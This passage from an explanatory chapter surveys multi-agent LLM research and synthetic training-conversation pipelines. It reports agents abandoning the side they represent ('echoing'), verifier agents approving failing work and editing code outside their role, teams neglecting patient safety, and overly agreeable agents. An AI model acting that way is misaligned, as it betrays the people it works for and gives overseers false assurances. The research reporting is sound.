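- The user agent gave no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gave an instruction, which indicates a role flip.
- The user agent sent the end-of-task marker.
- Either agent reached the model's token limit.
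- The conversation reached 40 messages.

None of these rules targets repeated instructions or empty promises, so both could remain in the data.

The 40-message limit restricts how much text the model has to process. The model rereads the whole conversation before writing each message, so a 40-message conversation involves 0 + 1 + … + 39 = 780 readings of earlier messages, compared with 190 for a 20-message conversation. Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the reading.

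### What CAMEL produced

To produce conversations in bulk, Li and colleagues had the model generate the roles and tasks too. It listed 50 assistant roles, 50 user roles and 10 tasks for each pair of roles, which gave 50 × 50 × 10 = 25,000 conversations. They named this set AI Society. They also produced a set of conversations about programming and two sets of single questions and answers, one in math and one in science.

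The CAMEL paper compared its solutions for 100 of the AI Society tasks with answers gpt-3.5-turbo wrote in one attempt. People cast 453 votes without knowing which solution was which. They preferred CAMEL's in 76.3% of votes and gpt-3.5-turbo's in 10.4%, and called the rest a draw. GPT-4, acting as a judge, preferred CAMEL's solution for 73% of these tasks and for 76% of 100 programming tasks.

The comparison favored CAMEL. Its conversations are long and untidy, so GPT-4 first summarized each one into a single solution. Li and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it could read longer texts, and the summary also hid the format that would have identified CAMEL's answer. But GPT-4 was a stronger model than the one that wrote the baseline answers, and it may have corrected or improved what it summarized. CAMEL also had up to 40 messages to work out a solution, while the baseline had one attempt that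 was not edited. The result shows that the whole procedure beat one quick answer, but not that the roles were responsible.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on all four datasets. They tested the result, CAMEL-7B, on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and on HumanEval+, a stricter version. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt passed.

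| Test | CAMEL-7B | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-7B | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 1 attempt | 14.0 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 69.4 |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 57.9 | 36.5 | 42.9 | 94.0 |
| HumanEval+, 1 attempt | 12.2 | – | 9.9 | 61.7 |
| HumanEval+, 100 attempts | 50.0 | – | 34.7 | 89.8 |

The improvement is modest with one attempt and larger with a hundred. Two of the four training sets contained no conversation between agents, so we can't tell from the scores how much the role-play contributed. Current models score far higher than any model in the table, but later pipelines for generating training conversations use versions of the loop.

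### A village of agents

CAMEL's agents had no memory beyond a single conversation. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) built 25 agents that remembered earlier events and ran them in a simulated village, Smallville, for two days of game time. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships, and a program stored each phrase as a first memory. Everything the agent then did or noticed went into the same store.

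Before an agent acted, the program had to choose which memories to put in the prompt. It gave each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms, for example 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush on a date. Relevance is the similarity between the memory's embedding and that of the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1, then adds them. The importance score helps the program retrieve facts that similarity alone would miss, such as the plumber's promise to the family with a new baby.

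Two further steps use the memories. The first is reflection, which happens when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. This occurs about two or three times a day. The model reads the latest 100 memories, proposes three questions about them, retrieves memories relevant to each, and writes conclusions that cite the evidence. Park and colleagues asked an agent called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection he chose Wolfgang, the dorm neighbor he passed most often, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

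The second step is planning. The model outlines the agent's day in five to eight parts, then breaks these down into hours and finally into periods of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent can choose actions that seem sensible at the time but don't add up to a sensible day. For example, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00 when he had no plan.

To test these parts, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. Answers from the full system came first, followed by those from agents without reflection, then those from agents without reflection or planning. Crowdworkers who had watched an agent's life and answered in its place came fourth, though they were not actors or experts, and agents with no memories came last. The study measured believability, a lower standard than accuracy, because no real village existed to compare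 with Smallville.

In the best-known example, Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end of the second day, 12 other agents had heard about it through conversation, and five of them came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they had conflicting plans, and four said they were interested but made no plans to go.

The agents were also too agreeable. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to the party, and she rarely refused, although neither suited her character. Over time she took on their interests and said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that this agreeableness comes from the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative. In a simulation meant to study how opinions spread, it could make people look far easier to persuade than they are.

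### Encounters with private goals

Agreeable agents have more trouble when their partner wants something different. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) tested this by giving each agent a goal that its partner can't see. In one scenario, a man is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write 90 scenarios and 40 characters with jobs, values and secrets. The relationship between two characters determines what each knows about the other. Friends see everything except secrets, while strangers see nothing. The agents take turns to speak, gesture, act, stay silent or leave, for up to 20 turns. A judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions. Both people and GPT-4 served as judges, and the last column gives the correlation between their scores when models played the characters.

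| Dimension | Range | What the judge considers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal | 0.71 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Money and other material gains or losses | 0.62 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | 0.56 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behavior that fits the character | 0.45 |
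| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained | 0.33 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Broken norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Secrets given away | 0.22 |

GPT-4 was therefore a fair judge of whether an agent got what it wanted and a poor judge of whether it kept a secret.

Zhou and colleagues also had people play the characters in 20 difficult tasks. With human partners, people averaged 6.15 for goal completion and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. When bargaining, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its target price, so any further negotiation pushed the price above it. People opened lower. They also held out for what they wanted, while GPT-4 tended to offer a compromise. However, Zhou and colleagues had chosen these tasks because they were hard for GPT-4, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary encounters.

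GPT-4 and people received nearly the same believability scores, 9.25 and 9.10. Yet GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and it always restated its partner's last point before answering. GPT-4 also assigned the scores, and its believability ratings of human players correlated at only 0.27 with people's ratings. A builder who wants a realistic customer would learn more from counting words than from this score.

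The models in that study are now old, but the environment is still in use. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used the judge's scores to train social agents. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) had the same characters meet repeatedly and found that goal completion declined over the series for agents with a simple memory, while people stayed consistent.

### Agents that take their partner's side

An agent can also stop pursuing its own goal altogether. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between an agent acting for a customer and one acting for a seller. In one hotel booking, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel agent accepted. Shekkizhar and colleagues call this form of role flipping "echoing". It occurred in newer models than CAMEL's, and with much less rigid prompts.

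Shekkizhar and colleagues ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel rooms, cars and business supplies. Depending on the model, 5% to 70% of these sales conversations contained echoing. A model judged whether each conversation contained echoing, and it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. GPT-5 had some of the lowest rates, at 2% to 10%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, at 64% to 73%. Rates also varied by setting, with GPT-4o echoing in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations.

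Echoing is easy to miss because the conversations still end in a deal. About 93% of all runs finished with a completed transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only among those. It typically began around the eighth turn, so a test with short conversations may also miss it.

Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasize the company's side of such exchanges. This would fit the view that a persona is a layer over the trained Assistant, since sellers answer questions and propose options, much as the Assistant does. Agents can lose their persona with human partners too, but a person will usually notice and object.

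Models that reason before replying echoed only slightly less often than other models (in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7%), and the amount of reasoning made no difference. Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue reduced echoing in some models but hardly changed it in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The most effective measure was to make the agent state its role in a separate field in every reply. The program removed the field before passing on the message. With this format, the echoing rate was about 9%. Shekkizhar and colleagues couldn't test it on the Gemini 2.5 models, so that figure leaves out the model that echoed most. A supplier that plans to have a simulated plumber call its own chatbot could easily add such a field.

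### Software teams with job roles

Other builders give a group of agents a shared goal and divide the work by profession. *MetaGPT* (2023) describes a simulated software company with five roles, each with its own goal and constraints. As *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) explains, they work in a fixed order:

1. The product manager turns the request into a requirements document.
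2. The architect uses it to design the files and the connections between them.
3. The project manager turns the design into a list of tasks.
4. The engineer writes the files one at a time.
5. The quality engineer writes tests, runs them and fixes errors, for up to five rounds.

The agents pass documents to each other rather than chatting, so they are less likely to get stuck thanking each other. But each role works from the previous role's output, so an early mistake carries into later work. For example, files can end up where the architect's plan put them instead of where the task requires them.

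*ChatDev* (2023) divides a software project into design, coding and testing, splits each phase into small tasks, and has two roles discuss each task using CAMEL's inception prompting. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), a chief executive and a chief technology officer handle the design, and there are seven roles in total. ChatDev's agents ask for missing details before they answer, to avoid making things up, whereas CAMEL discouraged questions from the assistant because they could cause a role flip.

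### Teams against a single model

A team of agents makes many calls to a model, so it may do better than a single agent only because it uses more computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared teams with single agents on equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

They begin with a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that agents in a team pass on. The agents write *M* from *C*, so *M* can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

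*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A single agent that makes perfect use of *C* should therefore do at least as well as any team. Real models don't make perfect use of a long text, so a team may still do better in practice.

The experiments used questions that require several linked facts. In the "parallel roles" team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each received a quarter of the budget, and another agent combined their work. The "sequential" team divided the question into steps. In "debate", two agents criticized each other's answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

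| Thinking tokens | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Sequential | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Parallel roles | 36.3 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| Debate | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The teams beat the single agent only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too small for useful reasoning. With 10,000 tokens, the team with roles did almost as well as the single agent. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the text given to one of the models with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent.

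Teams of agents can also do better than single agents on long tasks. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tested agents on reconciling a ledger in which some steps depended on much earlier ones. A system that gave each agent five steps beat a single agent at every length tested. The advantage came from dividing the job into short pieces, which doesn't require personas.

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) tests what roles contribute to a team of three agents working on hard math and science problems. The original team had a planner, an executor and a reviewer. When the role instructions were removed and the number of agents and calls stayed the same, the agents stopped dividing the work and each gave its own answer. The team's first submitted answers were no less accurate than with roles.

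The team with roles recovered from wrong answers less often than the team without roles. If the last agent approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that knew the solution and returned a hint if the answer was wrong. The reviewer often withheld approval, so the team with roles received fewer hints. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but submitted an answer in every cycle, the share of failed problems that the team went on to solve rose from 20% to 61%, in a test of 400 problems with one model. Few real projects have an evaluator that already knows the answer, and a cautious reviewer makes more sense when a wrong submission would do more harm.

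However, a reviewer is useful only if it can recognize bad work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave a planner, an executor and a verifier separate access rights, so that only the executor could edit files. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic test, they approved it 49% of the time. In a comparison on 155 tasks, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points.

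The full team scored only 0.5 points more than a single agent on these tasks, which could be chance. The team was 15.7 points ahead on the 20% of tasks where the single agent had done worst, and 7 to 10 points behind on the 60% where the single agent had done best. Some of this pattern may also be chance, because a task can be in the bottom 20% just because the single agent had a bad run. Almost any second attempt at that task would then look like an improvement.

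Kim and colleagues also tested roles that existed only in the prompt. Pass rates were about the same as with enforced access, but the verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times, up from 72. A high score from a team with prompted roles therefore doesn't prove that the agents kept to their roles.

Using different models for different roles seems to help more than job titles do. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) found that three-agent teams built from one model used three calls but were only as accurate as a single agent, and that the gains came from combining models. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), GPT-4o mini did no better with a professional label than with no role. Tools attached to a role helped only when they constrained how the agent worked.

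### Naming a safety lead

Roles can also determine who is responsible for the result. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

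No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost per patient would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445, which was over budget. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 patients and missing at least half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

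A single agent usually favored safety more than a team did. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who each wrote one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a more capable model doesn't reliably make a safer team.

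Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the average gap. But the model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap less well.

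Several obvious remedies, including a group chat and peer review among the agents, were unreliable. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap between the team and a single agent either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, did help. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points across the models, slightly more than the 24-point gap. The effect was uneven for two of the five models.

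The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, which raised the share by 32 points. The specification seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work, though it didn't make agents test more. An independent ethics lead also helped teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with plans such as evading sanctions. All the teams ran on Claude models, so the arrangement still needs testing on other models.

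## Generating training conversations

Conversations between agents can become training data for other models, as CAMEL's did. Developers generate this data because real conversations with customers are private, slow to collect and expensive to label. The plumber's supplier, for example, may want a chatbot that handles calls about late deliveries but have only a few dozen good transcripts. It can have agents play the customers and fine-tune a model on the conversations that go well. It is hard to tell which conversations went well and to keep thousands of them from sounding alike.

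### From personas to training examples

A typical pipeline has six steps:

1. Choose personas and scenarios. A scenario fixes what the customer wants and what the company's records contain.
2. Decide which sides to simulate. A model can write both, or the builder can keep real customers' messages and generate only the replies.
3. Generate the conversations.
4. Check them, with a program where possible and a model judge elsewhere.
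5. Remove near-duplicates by comparing shared words and then embeddings, as builders do with personas.
6. Fine-tune the assistant on the rest. Training usually counts only the assistant's replies, so the model learns to answer customers rather than imitate them.

Suppose the supplier combines its 500 personas with four scenarios, such as a late delivery and a wrong part.

| Stage | Share kept | Remaining |
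|---|---|---|
| Draft tasks (500 × 4) | | 2,000 |
| Tasks that pass the checks | 70% | 1,400 |
| Conversations that end correctly | 67% | 938 |
| Conversations left after removing near-duplicates | 90% | 844 |

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the 70% and 67% success rates for a similar pipeline in *APIGen-MT*. The other numbers are invented. The conversations in *APIGen-MT* averaged six customer turns and seven tool calls, which are the agent's requests for a program to look up or change something. If a program makes a training example from each reply and tool call, 844 conversations of that length yield about 11,000 examples.

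The checks also change the mix of customers. Suppose half of the 1,400 tasks involve patient customers, with whom the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and half involve difficult ones, with whom it succeeds 54% of the time. Of the 938 successes, 560 involve patient customers and 378 involve difficult ones. The share of difficult customers has dropped from 50% to 40%, although the chatbot needs the most practice with them. Retrying failed tasks can restore some of the balance. Prabhakar and colleagues tried each task up to three times and suggest that later work could also train on the failures as contrasting examples.

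### One model on both sides

The cheapest design has one model write the whole conversation. *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gave ChatGPT a question from Quora or Stack Overflow and asked for a complete dialogue about it between a person and an AI. This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100. Writing each dialogue in one go kept the cost down but made the AI's replies shorter than ChatGPT's usual answers. For a later version, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT regenerate the replies one at a time, which roughly quadrupled their average length for the Quora questions.

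Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, used two copies of ChatGPT to create UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million dialogues. When the copy playing the user was given only the conversation so far, it tended to start acting as the assistant, the same role flipping that occurred in CAMEL. They gave it various personalities to prevent this. They also filtered out excessive thanks.

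Neither pipeline checked the answers against a source of facts, even though Xu and colleagues also generated 47,000 medical dialogues. ChatGPT rated samples of both datasets for coherence, and each averaged 9.06 out of 10. But coherent dialogues can still contain factual errors, and ChatGPT was rating dialogues it had written.

### A user with a persona and a separate assistant

A newer design gives the user a persona and has another model answer. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) starts from existing conversations, mostly from WildChat's logs of real users, with some from UltraChat and an NVIDIA dataset. A model rewrites each user message in a persona's voice while trying to keep the request the same.

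Their 743,010 personas describe how people type as well as who they are, with separate entries for punctuation, typos, emoji and so on. On 800 prompts, a model judge found the persona's style in 69% of rewrites based on these profiles. One-line personas like those in Persona Hub had little effect on style, though a detail such as a job title may change what a simulated user asks about. The judge found the persona's style in 5.5% of rewrites based on one-line personas, compared with 3.1% of rewrites without a persona.

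A model then writes a new reply to each rewritten message. The model's prompt includes the persona, but the stored conversation doesn't, so the trained assistant has to learn from the user's messages alone. If a conversation continues, a judge checks that the original user's next message still makes sense after the new reply. If it doesn't, a model revises the reply up to twice. A final judge checks for six kinds of failure, including using the wrong language, inventing personal experience and not addressing the request. The release contains 1,237,976 (77%) of the 1,606,837 candidate conversations and covers 85 languages.

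The judge rated 97% of the rewrites as keeping the user's intent. In a stricter check, only about three in four turns kept the request with nothing added or dropped. Messages grew longer for personas who write at length but hardly shrank for terse ones. Doan and colleagues don't claim that people of a given country or occupation actually write like their personas.

To test the data, they fine-tuned Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On most standard benchmarks, it did about as well as a version trained on the original conversations, and it adapted its style more to the user. When they restyled only the user's messages and kept the old replies, the trained model became worse at following instructions. A builder who restyles the user's messages should therefore generate new replies too.

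### A customer, an agent and a database

When an assistant's job is to change records, a program can check the outcome. If a customer asks to cancel an order, the program can check the database to see whether the assistant canceled it. Prabhakar and colleagues built their pipeline around this kind of check, using the tools and rules of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with retail and airline settings.

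First, a model writes a blueprint for each task, with the customer's request, the changes the agent should make and the information it should give. The model draws on the company's rules, sample records and a persona from Persona Hub. A program tries out the changes in a test database and runs tests for broken rules. Then a committee of models votes on whether the changes would satisfy the request. Failed blueprints go back with comments to the model that wrote them, which raised the success rate from 28% to 70%.

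To create longer tasks, the pipeline joins several approved ones for the same persona and checks the result against the rules again. This catches conflicts such as a customer who returns and cancels the same order.

Next, a simulated customer received the request and revealed it gradually to an agent played by GPT-4o. Because customers sometimes strayed from their instructions or let the agent sway them, Prabhakar and colleagues generated four candidates for each customer message and had the model critique them and choose the best. They kept a conversation only if the final database and the information given to the customer matched the blueprint.

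The largest model trained on this data solved 56.2% of τ-bench tasks. GPT-4o, which had played the agent in the training conversations, solved 52.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 38.2%. A model can outperform the one that generated its training data because the data leaves out that model's failures. But the training tasks used the benchmark's own tools and rules, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with them. On a separate test of tool use over several turns, the same model scored 75%, while GPT-4o scored 48% at best. Other tool-use data in its training may have helped.

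The database check doesn't cover the conversation, so an agent that misquoted a rule halfway through could still pass by making the right change at the end.

| Design | What the pipeline checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One model on both sides | Format and, in UltraChat, excessive politeness | Truth of the answers, realism of the user |
| User with a persona, separate assistant | Request, style, language and obvious failures, mostly with a model judge | Facts against an outside source, whether such people write this way |
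| Customer and tool-using agent | Final records and information given, with a program | Statements made along the way, realism of the customer |

The approach is still in use. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an open NVIDIA model whose tool-use training conversations come from a six-stage synthetic pipeline. The pipeline simulates both the user and the environment, so its results also depend on how well the simulated environment works.

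### How much persona data goes into a model

Persona-written data also appears in Tulu 3, an openly published mix for fine-tuning. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) counts 939,344 examples in the mix and lists persona-written subsets for math, algebra, code and instruction following.

*Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a small open model trained on a budget of $5,090, reports the proportions of a version of this mix used in one fine-tuning experiment. Instruction-following data, all from Persona Hub, made up 10% of the 82 million tokens that the model learned to produce. Math data made up 25% and code data 10%, and each included some persona-written problems. Persona-written data therefore made up more than 10% but less than 45% of the tokens.

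### Training against a simulated user

A fixed dataset gives a model examples of good replies, but doesn't include users' reactions to the model's own replies. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model talks with a simulated user and a judge or program scores their conversations.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used this method to teach an assistant to ask useful questions. Standard training scores one reply at a time, which favors an immediate answer even when the request is vague. Wu and colleagues instead have GPT-4o-mini play a user with a hidden goal, continue the conversation for a few turns and score the whole of it:

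score = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the final result with a reference solution. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The reward for a reply is its average score over several simulated continuations.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes the code at once and adds steps the user didn't request, such as removing common words. The trained model first asks which method the user prefers. A judge that rated only the reply itself scored the immediate code higher, but the new reward gave the question a higher score because it led to a working program later.

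Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. The best version solved 16.5% of a set of hard math problems in conversation with the simulated user. The original model solved 11.0%, or 12.5% when prompted to ask questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, satisfaction was 17.6% higher and the work took 10.4% less time with a trained model than with the original.

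Some participants complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the assistant asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it also did so on 28% of clear questions, up from about 10%.

### Which simulated users produce better assistants

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulator. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model:

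- Plain role-play: a prompt tells the model to act as a human user with a given aim.
- Real opening: the first message comes from a WildChat user, and the model plays the rest.
- Persona: the prompt adds a random description, such as an impatient user who expects short answers.
- Fine-tuned: the model has learned from the users' side of WildChat conversations.

Each conversation lasted up to five rounds. Two model judges with access to the user's aim scored it from 0 to 10, and that score was the reward. The table shows how the trained assistants did on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users with a checklist for each. It also shows their scores, rescaled to 100, in conversations with a plain role-played user and with a second fine-tuned user that was not used to train any of them.

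| Simulator used in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the original assistant | Score with plain role-play | Score with new fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Plain role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Real opening | 56.6% | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

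All four trained assistants look equally good when tested with the plain role-played user, but their scores differ by almost 10 points with the new fine-tuned user. A developer who trains and tests an assistant with the same role-played user would miss this difference.

WildBench may favor the fine-tuned simulator, since both come from WildChat. Suh and colleagues' study with people avoids this problem. Its 283 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least five turns, choosing between replies from two assistants at each turn. The assistant trained on plain role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the original (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained on plain role-play. Participants often called its replies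 personal and natural, though some found them too long.

This study with people did not include the persona simulator, so the evidence that personas help comes only from automatic tests. In those tests, personas did better than plain role-play but worse than fine-tuning.

Replacing the persona simulator's model with the newer and larger Qwen3-32B produced no significant gain. With fine-tuned simulators, however, the checklist score rose from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 64.8% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a persona writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

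On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over plain role-play also varied by type of task. It was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and there was no significant difference in math or coding, where an answer's quality depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM, whose role-played user did produce an assistant that people preferred, but the two studies used different rewards. In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues compared the conversation results with reference solutions and penalized length, while Suh and colleagues relied on judges' ratings. A good reward may partly make up for an unrealistic user. Suh and colleagues also tested only small assistants in open conversation, and a customer-service agent with a database to check might depend less on a realistic simulated customer.

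### Whether personas make text more varied

Developers usually add personas to a pipeline to make the data more varied, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared persona-written instructions from Persona Hub and Tulu 3 with two sets written by people. One measure was the compression ratio, or how much a program can shrink a text. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more variety. The human sets scored 2.47 and 2.58, while Persona Hub scored 2.84 and Tulu 3 scored 3.20. The persona-written instructions were also less varied on the other four measures. The comparison didn't include synthetic instructions written without personas, so personas may still have increased variety.

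In a second, more direct test, Kambhatla and colleagues had models answer 100 creative writing prompts with no persona, with a full persona from Persona Hub, and with only its first clause, such as "a PR manager". For Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio fell from 2.77 without a persona to 2.71 with either version. Asking for answers as short as people's, with no persona, lowered it further, to 2.57. For the larger DeepSeek-V3, full personas did slightly better than short ones, lowering the ratio from 2.36 to 2.27 instead of 2.30. These measures mostly capture wording, so the answers could differ more in their ideas.

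The same details can recur even when the facts differ. *Synonymix* (2026) reports that a "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor" kept appearing in life stories written for different personas. Sampling less probable versions didn't remove the repetition.

Doan and colleagues found that rewriting with personas made synthetic conversations more varied in style but made real users' messages somewhat less varied. A company that has real customer messages may therefore do better to leave them unchanged.

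*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by choosing personas that differ from one another. In its most effective method, a program finds personas with no close neighbors in embedding space, has a model rewrite them to be more unusual, and repeats the process. It then picks the five that are furthest apart.

In one test, Moon and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B for 25 uses for an everyday object, such as a tin can. They measured diversity by how widely the answers spread in embedding space, and a model judge rated creativity. The figures for the creativity prompt alone are calculated from the gains they report.

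| Condition | Diversity | Creativity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 3.10 | 4.08 |
| Creativity prompt, no personas | about 5.15 | about 3.19 | about 3.38 |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 3.39 | 3.38 |

Random personas made little difference to diversity, but evolved personas raised it by 79%. A prompt that asked for creative answers raised diversity much more, but also reduced usefulness more. Combining evolved personas with the prompt worked best.

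On a set of open-ended questions, Moon and colleagues estimated how many effectively different answers each batch of 50 contained. The estimate was 1.4 without personas, 2.2 with random personas and 2.8 with evolved ones, so evolved personas doubled the variety but it remained low.

The evolved personas are also unlike most people in the original pool. A set of five personas chosen to represent the pool closely matched about 90% of it, while the evolved set closely matched only 0.2%, so the supplier would also need ordinary callers. Moon and colleagues measured only the generated text and did not train a model on it, so they did not test whether the added variety produces a better assistant.

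## Training a model to play characters

In tests by Suh and colleagues, a simulated user fine-tuned on real people's messages made a better training partner than one given a persona prompt. Builders of fictional and historical characters have a similar choice. They can either describe the character in a prompt or train a model on what the character would say.

A prompt is usually enough for a character with one short scene, like the supplier's plumber. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that telling a model to answer like a British nobleman produces an elegant manner, but the character tends to slip over many turns, when the scene changes or when it has to make a decision. Training builds the manner into the model's weights. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, training kept historical figures in character better than a prompt alone. It can also store facts that don't fit in a prompt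 and teach the model which questions its character can't answer. But training requires data, and the main methods differ in where the character's lines come from.

### Scenes from a biography

Few historical figures left transcripts of their conversations, so Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, had GPT-3.5 invent them. The procedure has three steps:

1. A program splits the person's profile, usually a Wikipedia page, into passages.
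2. For each passage, the model lists scenes that probably took place, with a location and a short background.
3. The model expands each scene into a script, which includes the main character's thoughts but nobody else's.

Shao and colleagues trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B for each of nine characters, from Cleopatra to Voldemort, so that the characters' knowledge wouldn't mix. Each character had 1,400 to 2,200 training scenes, totaling about 750,000 words on average. Training took about an hour per character on eight processors.

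The researchers then interviewed the characters and had GPT-3.5 score the answers. The trained models scored higher than Alpaca and Vicuna, two prompted models also built on LLaMA 7B, on personality, memory, stability and avoiding knowledge the character shouldn't have. They roughly matched ChatGPT but were weaker at conveying the character's values.

When the interviewer asked Beethoven about his parents, Alpaca's version recalled a father who always encouraged him. The trained version described a father who beat him for his mistakes, which is closer to the biography. But it also said his mother supported him in Vienna by working as a seamstress. She died in Bonn in 1787, years before he settled in Vienna. A model that turns a biography into scenes has to make up details, and training on those scenes can make false details part of the character. GPT-3.5 had also written the scenes, so it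 was not an independent judge of their accuracy.

### Answers in a character's voice

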